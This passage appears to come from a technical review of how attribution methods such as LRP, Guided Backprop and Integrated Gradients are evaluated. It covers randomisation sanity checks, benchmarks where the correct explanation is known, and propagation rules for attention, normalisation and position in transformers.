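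Zheng and colleagues prove that in a large random layer the result approaches the input. A second theorem supports their claim that the similarity carries over from layer to layer. On VGG-16 with random weights, Guided Backprop and z-plus produced something like a copy of the photograph. With trained weights, the two methods kept the outline of the bird but lost the leaves and branches. Zheng and colleagues explain that the background no longer activates neurons in the higher layers, so the backward pass cannot recover it.

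Zheng and colleagues treat z-plus less exactly than Guided Backprop. They leave out the rule's normalisation because software rescales the finished heatmap anyway. But z-plus divides each neuron's relevance by a different number, which a single rescaling at the end can't reproduce.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a competing explanation, the rank-1 theorem, by setting most weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them. In one fully connected layer, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. They take the theorem to predict no change in the heatmaps, which instead lost much of their content. However, removing that many weights is likely to create columns of zeros and perpendicular columns, which the theorem explicitly excludes. The experiment therefore limits how widely the theorem applies but does not refute it.

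To challenge the argument about strong activations, they started the backward pass from either the strongest 10% or the weakest 10% of the active neurons in a layer. In the upper layers, both gave the same heatmap, so the heatmap can persist without strong activations. For z-plus, the rank-1 theorem predicts this result, because the starting relevance has little effect after enough layers.

Zheng and colleagues fed Guided Backprop heatmaps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier as if they were images. The network was more often right when the features behind its decision stayed much the same than when they changed greatly. This suggests that the heatmap can contain useful information even though it does not explain why the network chose one class over another.

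### Pass or fail

Binder and colleagues agree with Adebayo and colleagues that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. They accept the sanity check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation has any effect, but object to using its scores to rank methods that pass. They criticise its use as a "sole criterion" in the 2022 abstract, and warn against treating it as a "primary criterion" in the conference version (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023).

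The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also presents the check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A method that outputs random noise also passes, so an experimenter should at least confirm that the method gives the same heatmap twice for the same network.

Results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The gradient and Guided Backprop both passed, highlighting the object each network was trained to name. The 2025 account can explain why Guided Backprop passed here despite its earlier failures. A network trained only on shapes gains little from carrying information about the digit to its upper layers, so the digit drops out of the heatmap. But two classes of the same network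 share its lower layers, where Guided Backprop does not separate them.

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents again. One averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other avoids comparing heatmaps with SSIM and instead measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes when the whole network is random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), on satellite and aerial images, gives the second score as

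$$\frac{\xi_{random} - \xi_{trained}}{\xi_{trained}}$$

where $\xi$ is the complexity of the heatmap. An increase from 5 to 6 gives a score of 0.2. Since a noisy heatmap is already complex, noise should no longer be an advantage. The satellite study also still uses the SSIM between the heatmaps for two classes.

Another option is to randomise from the input upward. Binder and colleagues consider this more informative because it destroys the strong activations that otherwise persist. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the check in both directions and one layer at a time. Its attribution maps lost their structure after the first layer was randomised, in either direction.

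The objections to randomising weights do not apply when comparing heatmaps for two classes of a trained network. The network is intact and the two classes have different logits, so identical heatmaps cannot explain the difference. Some similarity is reasonable because classes share features, but an SSIM close to 1 for a random class is hard to defend. The objection that heatmaps depend too little on the class therefore still applies to z-plus and alpha 2 beta 1 when either rule is used throughout a network, and to the tested composites on ResNet-50.

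The same family of methods does well in occlusion tests, which is compatible with this result. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, and hiding it lowers the score of the correct class whether or not the heatmap is specific to that class. A picture with two objects is a harder test, because if the heatmap highlights both, some of the occlusion will cover the wrong one.

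## Tests where the correct explanation is known

Unlike the tests so far, the tests in this section compare a heatmap with a known correct one. Researchers can invent a task and calculate the target from the inputs with their own formula, so they know how much each input contributed. If a network learns the task almost perfectly, each input should contribute a similar amount to the network's output.

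The match is not guaranteed, because when two inputs are identical, the formula may use one and the network the other. The networks in these tests are also small. The deepest one described below has 12 layers and 28 possible answers, while ResNet-50 has 50 layers and 1,000 classes.

### A linear model that cancels noise

The simplest case, from Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, has two inputs. The first is a signal plus noise, $s + d$, and the second is the noise alone, $d$. A linear model with weights 1 and −1 recovers the signal exactly:

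$$y = 1 \cdot (s + d) - 1 \cdot d = s$$

In a linear model, LRP-0 multiplies each weight by its input, so the scores are $s + d$ and $-d$. With $s = 1$, the scores are 4 and −3 when $d = 3$, and −2 and 3 when $d = -3$. Changing only the noise $d$ reverses both signs, although the output is 1 in both cases. Checking conservation cannot reveal this, since the scores add up to 1 each time.

A change in the signal affects only the first input, so the signal lies in the direction (1, 0). The weights point in a different direction because they mainly serve to cancel the noise. If the noise entered the second input at twice the strength, the best weights would be 1 and −0.5, but the signal's direction would be the same. One therefore cannot find the signal's direction from the weights alone and has to look at the data.

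### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues estimate the signal in a neuron's input as $\hat{s} = a y$, where $y = w^T x$ is the neuron's sum without its bias and $a$ is a direction called the pattern. Many directions would reproduce *y*, so they add a condition. Once the estimated signal has been subtracted, the rest of the input should have no covariance with the output:

$$\mathrm{cov}[x - a y,\, y] = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

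Here $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of *y*. If signal and noise are independent, the first input in the example has covariance $\sigma_s^2$ with the output and the second has none. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which is correct.

A ReLU neuron only has to cancel noise when it is active, so the formula for deep networks uses averages over the training inputs with a positive sum, written $E_+$:

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[x y] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^T E_+[x y] - w^T E_+[x]\,E[y]}$$

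During the backward pass, PatternNet carries a signal *S* and PatternAttribution carries relevance. Both use only the active neurons *j*:

$$S_i = \sum_j a_{ij} S_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j w_{ij} a_{ij} R_j$$

The denominator of $a_+$ makes the products $w_{ij} a_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each neuron, so PatternAttribution conserves relevance. It uses the Deep Taylor rule and searches for a root in the direction of the pattern. Unlike in LRP-0, a neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions for every image that activates it.

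In the first example, PatternNet and PatternAttribution both return $(s, 0)$. They differ if the inputs are $2s + d$ and $s + d$, for which the same weights also output $s$. PatternNet returns $(2s, s)$ because both inputs contain the signal. PatternAttribution returns $(2s, -s)$ because the model subtracts the second input. LRP-0 would return $(2s + d, -s - d)$, which includes the noise $d$.

To learn the patterns, the software runs training images through the trained network and collects the averages for every neuron, without needing the labels. For VGG-16, this took Kindermans and colleagues three to four hours on four GPUs, using half of the ImageNet training set. After that, each explanation takes one backward pass.

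They then checked how much information about a neuron's output remained after subtracting the estimated signal. In the higher layers of VGG-16, using the weights as the signal direction did little better than a random direction, while the learned patterns removed much more of the information. In a pixel-removal test, the patterns for active neurons made the class probability fall fastest. The simpler covariance formula did worse than LRP-0, even though it solves the linear example perfectly, so a method that solves that example may still produce poor heatmaps in a deep network. The randomisation tests showed that PatternAttribution also loses information about the later layers.

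### Whether crediting the noise is an error

One can reply that the model does use the second input. With $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, setting that input to zero raises the output from 1 to 4, so the input's effect is −3, which equals its LRP-0 score. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a sensor failed needs this number, and PatternAttribution's score of zero would mislead them.

LRP-0 shows how the model calculates its output from the inputs, while the pattern methods show where the quantity the model detects appears in the data. Kindermans and colleagues say that visualisations of the function, the signal and the attribution complement each other, although they call LRP's result for the linear model incorrect. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which illustrates three LRP rules on the Lorenz-63 system of equations, recommends LRP for checking which variables a network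 relies on and whether this fits physical expectations.

Other researchers define importance through the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls a feature important only if it has a statistical dependency with the target. A suppressor variable, which helps a model only by cancelling noise, should therefore score zero. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists LRP among the methods that give suppressors nonzero scores. The definition suits a doctor who wants to know which measurements are linked to a disease, but a method that doesn't meet it can still describe the model accurately.

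### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) applied this definition to images of 64 by 64 pixels. A T-shaped or L-shaped figure on a noisy background determines the class. In one version they smoothed the noise, which correlated neighbouring pixels. A pixel beside the figure then helps the network estimate the noise on top of the figure, which makes it a suppressor. They ran 16 methods through Captum and iNNvestigate and measured, among other things, how much of the absolute attribution lay on the figures.

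Smoothing the background lowered the scores in most cases. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best on a task where both figures always appeared in fixed places. They did worse when the figure could move and rotate, because they tend to reproduce a fixed average shape. When the figure moved over a smoothed background, a simple edge filter that does not use the network beat nearly all the methods. Clark and colleagues could not name a best method overall, and they caution that the figures in the smoothed-background task stood out unusually well, which helps an edge filter.

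These studies generally kept the default settings for LRP, which in Captum means the epsilon rule throughout, so their results provide little evidence about the choice of rule. *Feature salience* (2026) tests both the epsilon and the alpha-beta rule on images with and without a watermark and on darkened and brightened images. It concludes, as its full title states, that salience, "not task-informativeness", drives explanations. The paper averages absolute scores over the colour channels, so its test cannot show whether a rule gets the signs right.

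*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) continues the work on suppressors outside LRP. It proposes PatternLocal, another method based on patterns, and tests it on the same images with suppressors and on brain scans with artificial lesions.

### Synthetic sea temperatures

Two geoscience benchmarks do test the signs. In the earlier one, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. They gave every point its own function made of straight segments and added the results:

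$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0$$

The correct attribution of point *i*, relative to a map of zeros, is $C_i(x_i)$. A fully connected network with six hidden layers explained more than 99% of the variance in new samples, while a linear model explained 65%.

Across 100,000 test maps, the average correlation with the correct attribution was about 0.8 for LRP-0, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The correlation was almost zero for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, because they measure sensitivity. Even a perfect method might not reach a correlation of 1, since the network only approximates *F*.

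The z-plus rule did worse than LRP-0. Its scores all have the sign of the prediction, even at some points that pushed the prediction the other way. In one example it gave the whole Atlantic positive relevance, although the Atlantic had lowered the prediction. Across the test set, its maps matched the absolute size of the correct contributions better than they matched the positive contributions alone. The problem disappeared when Mamalakis and colleagues applied z-plus to a linear model. In a deeper network, z-plus can leave out the paths through which an input lowers the output, as it did for $x_1$ in the small two-input network.

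### Circles and squares

For convolutional networks, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, drew outlines of circles and squares on images of 65 by 65 pixels. Pixels on an outline have the value 1 and all others 0. The outlines vary randomly in number, size and position, and never overlap. The network has to decide whether the circles or the squares cover more pixels.

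The correct attribution follows from the counting rule. For the class "squares", each pixel of a square counts +1, each pixel of a circle −1 and each empty pixel 0. For the class "circles", the signs are reversed. The network had three pairs of convolutional and pooling layers followed by three fully connected layers. It was trained on 450,000 images and classified slightly more than 99% of another 50,000 correctly.

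The table gives approximate correlations with the correct attribution for the example images. Mamalakis and colleagues also calculated the correlations for many images but did not publish the numbers. They report that the composite without the flat rule was systematically the best and z-plus the worst.

| Method | Correlation | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Composite: LRP-0 in fully connected layers, z-plus in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 | no relevance for pixels with the value zero |
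| The same composite with the flat rule at the bottom | 0.7 | coarse map |
| LRP-0, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 | noise, and no relevance for zeros |
| Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values | 0.5–0.6 | noise |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 | wrong signs |
| z-plus, Deep Taylor Decomposition | 0.1–0.2 | wrong signs |

One example contains two squares with 270 pixels in total and a circle with 180. LRP-0 gave mostly positive relevance to the squares and mostly negative relevance to the circle, but its map was speckled. Z-plus gave all three shapes positive relevance, so its map did not show that the circle was evidence against the answer. PatternAttribution had the same flaw.

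In another image, the circle was larger, and the team explained the rejected class, "squares". The logit for that class was negative, so z-plus gave every frame negative relevance, including the squares that supported the class. Deep Taylor Decomposition returned nothing because it is defined only for positive outputs. The composite got the signs right in both images, with little noise.

The success of the composite without the flat rule depended on how the images encoded the frames. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep every prediction the same. LRP-0, z-plus and the composite without the flat rule then gave the frames no relevance and mostly highlighted their borders. The maps from the composite with the flat rule didn't change, because the flat rule ignores pixel values. The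 maps from PatternAttribution and Deep SHAP changed little.

Integrated Gradients also failed, but only because its reference was still an image of zeros. With a reference of −1 everywhere, it would have produced its original map. The box rule might have solved the problem for LRP, since its limits can shift with the data, but the team did not test it.

The supposedly correct answer is also less certain here than for the sea temperatures. The labels show only which shape covers more area, so the network doesn't have to weight every pixel equally. If it recognised squares by their corners, a faithful map would highlight the corners and score lower. The supposedly correct answer has the same value all along a frame, which favours smooth maps, such as those from z-plus layers.

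### Questions about rendered scenes

A more realistic test uses computer-generated pictures of 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, trained a network to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that creates each scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere, and those pixels serve as the correct explanation. The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about one object, and 100,000 questions that may involve comparing, relating or counting objects.

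The first of its two measures, mass accuracy, is the share of total relevance that lies inside the mask. The second, rank accuracy, is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, counting only as many pixels as the mask contains. The table shows averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The target covers 2.6% of the picture on average, so an even spread of relevance would give a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

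| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP: z-plus with the box rule at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Excitation Backprop (z-plus in every layer) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Among the LRP variants, composites with the epsilon rule in the last three layers matched the best variant or scored slightly lower. Extending the epsilon rule to all the fully connected layers lowered the scores, and using it throughout the network gave very poor results. The methods ranked in much the same order on the complex questions.

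The mask is the correct explanation only if the network uses the object that the question is about. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which a network can answer correctly only by using that object. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02 on these questions, which suggests that the network used the object for the other questions too. In one case, the network answered that a yellow ball was brown, and LRP placed all the relevance outside the ball, apparently on a brown cylinder. This map has an accuracy of zero but probably explains the mistake correctly, which is why Arras and colleagues left wrong answers out of the test.

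The way the team combined the three colour channels limits what the ranking shows. The benchmark requires one positive number per pixel, so the team tried ten ways of combining the channels and kept the best for each method. For mass accuracy, the best was usually to sum the squares of the channel scores, which gives large scores extra weight and removes the signs, so a rule isn't penalised for confusing evidence for an answer with evidence against it.

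The team also chose each method's settings using the same questions as for the final scores. This matters most for methods that are sensitive to their settings, such as Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.71 with an average colour as its reference but only 0.27 with a black image. However, z-plus scored 0.80 with no special input rule, which suggests that tuning does not explain most of LRP's lead. Samek, who helped develop LRP, said in BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations* that he was "extremely happy" with LRP's place among the best methods.

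Arras and colleagues see the results as a challenge to the randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop and z-plus failed. But the two sets of results can both be true. The question varies in the benchmark, and z-plus heatmaps do respond to the question. z-plus fails when heatmaps for two answers to the same question are compared, and the benchmark doesn't include that comparison.

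### Where the rankings agree and reverse

| Method | Sea temperatures | Circles and squares | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, or epsilon throughout | among the best | middle | very poor |
| z-plus | below LRP-0 | worst | best |
| Composite | not tested | best | equal to z-plus or slightly worse |
| Integrated Gradients | among the best | middle | third |
| Gradient times Input | among the best | middle | ninth of eleven |

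Composites did well in both tests that included them, and Integrated Gradients was never among the worst when it had a suitable reference. The ranking of z-plus reversed most clearly, from last when the scoring counted signs to first when it removed them. Signs explain only part of this, because z-plus also did worse than LRP-0 on the sea temperatures when the comparison used absolute values.

Noise probably accounts for much of LRP-0's decline. LRP-0 did well on the fully connected network, and its maps showed some speckle on the circles and squares. Mamalakis and colleagues then tested it on a climate network almost twice as deep, which counts bands of water vapour called atmospheric rivers. That task has no correct explanation to compare the maps with, but the LRP-0 maps were too noisy to interpret.

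The tasks also differ in what an input of zero means. In the sea temperatures and the original circles and squares, an input of zero contributes nothing, which suits LRP-0 and Gradient times Input. The rendered scenes have a grey background with non-zero values, so these methods can assign relevance to the background. Arras and colleagues expect that Gradient times Input would have done better if they had shifted the pixel values to average zero.

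The composite achieved its good results on networks that end in three fully connected layers. None of these benchmarks includes a network like ResNet-50, on which composites did badly in the randomisation tests.

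## Tests on transformers and language models

Most of the networks tested so far were convolutional classifiers, whose neurons add up their inputs with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, also multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. Such a product has no fixed weight, so a propagation rule must specify how much relevance each factor receives.

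### Why attention and normalisation break the rules

A transformer splits its input into tokens (word fragments or image patches) and represents each one as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, every token collects information from the others. The layer calculates a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* for each token, and compares the query of token *j* with the key of every token *i*. The softmax turns the resulting matching scores $z_{ji}$ into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

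$$z_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{z_{ji}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{jm}}}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} v_i$$

Here *d* is the length of a key. Both factors of each term $A_{ji} v_i$ depend on the input. If LRP-0 is applied to each factor in turn, with the other treated as a fixed weight, each factor receives the full relevance of the term, so the total doubles.

The softmax causes a different problem. When the matching scores of *N* tokens are all zero, it still gives each token a weight of 1/*N*. Part of its output, much like a bias, therefore doesn't come from its inputs.

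Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a group of numbers and divides the results by their standard deviation, so every output depends on all the inputs. Inputs of 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, and so do inputs of 6 and 2, because multiplying all the inputs by the same factor does not change the outputs. The Gradient times Input scores add up to the rate at which the output changes under this scaling, so their total is close to zero.

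In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that Gradient times Input passes only a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ of the relevance through a layer normalization step, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance remains. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the summed Gradient times Input scores were almost anticorrelated with the output they were supposed to explain.

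### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues' solution is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer with weights $A_{ji}$, and LRP-0 applies:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} v_i}{\sum_m A_{jm} v_m} R(o_j)$$

All the relevance flows through the values, and the queries and keys receive none. Later authors call this method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". The game framework handles attention the same way. A programmer can implement the method by marking the two quantities as constants and then running Gradient times Input, which takes no longer than the unmodified calculation.

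Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They started from a text of blank tokens, restored the original tokens from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The table shows the scores for three of their nine datasets, and higher scores are better.

| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
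| Gradient times Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| Fixed attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| Fixed normalisation only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Both (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation rule. Holding only the attention weights constant helped a little on two of these datasets and hurt slightly on the third, so the results are much weaker evidence about how to handle attention.

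### Propagating through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that CP-LRP leaves out part of the calculation. It cannot show why the network attended to one token rather than another, or assign relevance to neurons that produce queries and keys. Their method, AttnLRP, first divides the relevance of the output $o_j$ over the terms $A_{ji} v_i$ in proportion to their size, and then gives half of each term's share to the attention weight and half to the value. For the softmax they derived the rule

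$$R(z_i) = z_i \Big( R(A_i) - A_i \sum_m R(A_m) \Big)$$

The bracket is positive if a weight holds more than its proportional share of the relevance. The matching score $z_i$ is also a product of two terms, a query and a key, so its relevance is again split in half. AttnLRP handles the division in layer normalisation much as CP-LRP does, by passing the relevance through unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues derive all these rules from Taylor expansions, but around different kinds of points. They expand the softmax at the actual input and let a bias term absorb the remainder, while they expand the normalisation at zero, with nothing absorbed. They have practical reasons for both choices. Expanding the normalisation at the actual input, for instance, would lose nearly all the relevance. But Sixt and Landgraf criticised Deep Taylor Decomposition for this same freedom to choose the expansion point,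 so the derivation alone does not show that the rules are right.

The bias term in the softmax also keeps the computation numerically stable. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers required the softmax to conserve relevance, which can assign relevance to a matching score of zero, and the rule applied next then divides by that zero. On the language model LLaMA 2-7B, Achtibat and colleagues found relevance scores of up to $10^{15}$ with two such versions, compared with scores between −4 and 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

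### One attention step under both methods

Take two tokens with values of 4 and −4. The second token has a query of 1, and the keys are 1.1 and 0, so the matching scores are also 1.1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output for the second token is

$$o = 0.75 \cdot 4 + 0.25 \cdot (-4) = 3 - 1 = 2$$

CP-LRP gives the values relevances of 3 and −1. AttnLRP gives them half of that, 1.5 and −0.5, and gives the same amounts to the two attention weights, which therefore hold 1 in total. The softmax rule then yields

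$$R(z_1) = 1.1 \cdot (1.5 - 0.75) \approx 0.82, \qquad R(z_2) = 0 \cdot (-0.5 - 0.25) = 0$$

The first token's key and the second token's query each receive half of the 0.82.

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Key of token 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Value of token 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Key of token 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Query of token 2 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 0 | 0.18 |
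| **Token 1 in total** | **3** | **1.91** |
| **Token 2 in total** | **−1** | **−0.09** |

CP-LRP and AttnLRP give different but defensible accounts of the same calculation. Under CP-LRP, token 2 is clear evidence against the output because its value is negative. Under AttnLRP, token 2 scores close to zero because its query also directed most of the attention to token 1, which raised the output.

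The softmax can absorb much more. If both values were 2, the output would be 2 regardless of the attention weights, and AttnLRP would correctly give the matching scores no relevance. But the weights would still receive half of the total relevance, and the softmax would absorb that entire half.

### The case for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods on an image transformer and three language models. For the first three rows of the table, they measured the area between the two removal curves, the score that Lee and Millan Arias later used for DynamicLRP. For the last two rows, they counted how often the most relevant token was inside the correct answer to a question about a text. Higher values are better in all five rows.

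| Model and task | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 2.53 (epsilon), 6.06 (gamma) | 6.19 | 4.71 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, next word in Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 | 9.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, question answering | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Flan-T5-XL, question answering | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Among the other methods, a sampled form of SHAP did best on images. On text, the best was gradient-weighted attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers and weights them by their gradients.

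On images, the choice of rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of the softmax. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule more than doubled CP-LRP's score, and AttnLRP, which also used gamma, scored only 0.13 higher than CP-LRP with gamma. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax in image transformers when speed matters. They searched for the gamma settings on these models and warn that other models may need different ones.

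AttnLRP's lead is larger on language models, but only part of it comes from the attention rules. In the feed-forward layers of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, one signal multiplies another, and Mixtral also uses a softmax to route each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Ali and colleagues gave no rules for these parts, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by holding one factor fixed. They then replaced the CP-LRP rules with their own, one type of layer at a time. On Mixtral, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, then to 0.78 with the feed-forward rules and 0.96 with the routing rules. On LLaMA 2, the attention rules accounted for about half of the gain.

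Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also use parts of the text outside the answer, so the question-answering scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than the removal scores. On a second measure, the overlap between all positively scored tokens and the answer, AttnLRP scored 0.72 on Mixtral, below the 0.83 of AtMan, which suppresses the attention to one token at a time.

### Disagreement with leave-one-out

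Leave-one-out is occlusion applied to single tokens. It needs one forward pass per token, so a method that predicts the same result in one backward pass would save a lot of computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LRP does this and raises two objections to AttnLRP.

Their first objection concerns the equal split of products. For inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the product is 24. If a network calculates it as (2 · 3) · 4, AttnLRP's rule gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If the network calculates 2 · (3 · 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, so its explanation should not change. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every input in both cases, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

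You and colleagues confirmed this with two small digit-recognition networks. Both had the same weights and used attention without a softmax, which allows the two multiplications to be done in either order. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so passing the invariance test did not make the method a good substitute.

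This objection is weaker for ordinary transformers, because the softmax comes between the two multiplications and prevents such regrouping. AttnLRP's rule would give each input 8 under either grouping if it were applied to all three factors at once. You et al. suggest a similar repair for transformers, in which software would treat a larger block of the attention layer as one unit, a form of canonisation.

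The second objection is that AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slope at the current matching scores, but removing a token is a large change. A study by You and colleagues compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on two versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, trained to judge film reviews. "Removal" is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, and higher is better.

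| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On the short SST reviews, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. On the longer IMDB reviews, the difference almost disappeared. You et al. suspect this is because the words in long reviews overlap more in meaning.

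They conclude that the softmax rule causes much of the error, mainly in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, since bypassing the softmax in the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, compared with only 0.29 for the first six. On IMDB, however, bypassing it in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from bypassing it in the first seven to nine. Switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP also removes the equal split between attention weights and values, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

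Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. On IMDB, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores gave a removal score of 3.14, less than half the score of either LRP method. The removal test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removed single tokens, which may explain some of the gap. Redundancy probably explains more, because leave-one-out, like any occlusion method, can give low scores to two words that carry the same information.

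In the two-token example, neither LRP method captures the effect of hiding a token, which moves all the attention to the other one. Hiding token 1 lowers the output from 2 to −4, and hiding token 2 as a source raises it to 4. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 6 and −2, in the same proportion as CP-LRP's 3 and −1, but only because the two values are exact opposites. With values of 4 and 2, the output is 3.5 and the leave-one-out scores are 1.5 and −0.5. Token 2 lowers the output by drawing attention away from a larger value, but CP-LRP gives it a score of 0.5 and AttnLRP about 0.35, as if it raised the output.

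The two research groups' removal results partly conflict. AttnLRP did better on film reviews with LLaMA 2, but CP-LRP did better on IMDB with BERT. About half of AttnLRP's lead with LLaMA 2 came from multiplying feed-forward layers, which BERT lacks. The evidence therefore favors AttnLRP on models with such layers, but is mixed on its treatment of the softmax.

### The share that belongs to position

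Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Some add a position vector to each token at the input. Others, including the LLaMA models, rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods give no relevance to either kind of position information.

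For position vectors, their rule follows the ordinary epsilon rule for a sum. If a token contributes 3 and its position contributes 1 to a number with relevance 4, the position receives a relevance of 1. They treat a rotation as a factor in a product and give it half of the relevance that reaches the rotated query or key. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, position accounted for 17%, 22% and 9% of total relevance.

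Bakish and colleagues constructed a tiny model whose output depends only on position. AttnLRP gives every token a score of zero. They call this unfaithful, although zero is right if the score is meant to describe the token's content. Leaving out position matters because a reader cannot see where the output came from.

The tests compared the method with AttnLRP, the baseline. The table shows results for LLaMA 2-7B on film reviews as tokens were restored in order of relevance.

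| Method | Class probability (higher is better) | Squared error of the output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 |
| Content and position | 0.796 | 6.521 |
| Content and position, without separate totals per layer | 0.759 | 7.124 |

The scores based only on position come close to AttnLRP's, so they contain useful information. Combining the two gives only a small gain on most measures. On LLaMA 3-8B, the class probability measure rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next word.

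The last row of the table shows that the gain also depends on how the software adds up the scores. The full method keeps a separate positional total for each layer and adds only the positive parts. Without this step, the class probability measure fell below AttnLRP's. Discarding the negative parts also means the final scores no longer conserve relevance, although Bakish and colleagues prove that the rules themselves do. On images, their method was better at identifying unimportant patches in all three sizes of DeiT, but worse at identifying important ones in the smallest.

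### Locating components inside a language model

Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models look for circuits, small groups of components that produce a particular behaviour. The standard test, activation patching, runs the model on one text, replaces the activation of a single component with its activation on a slightly different text, and measures the change in the output. This takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's difference in activation by the corresponding gradient.

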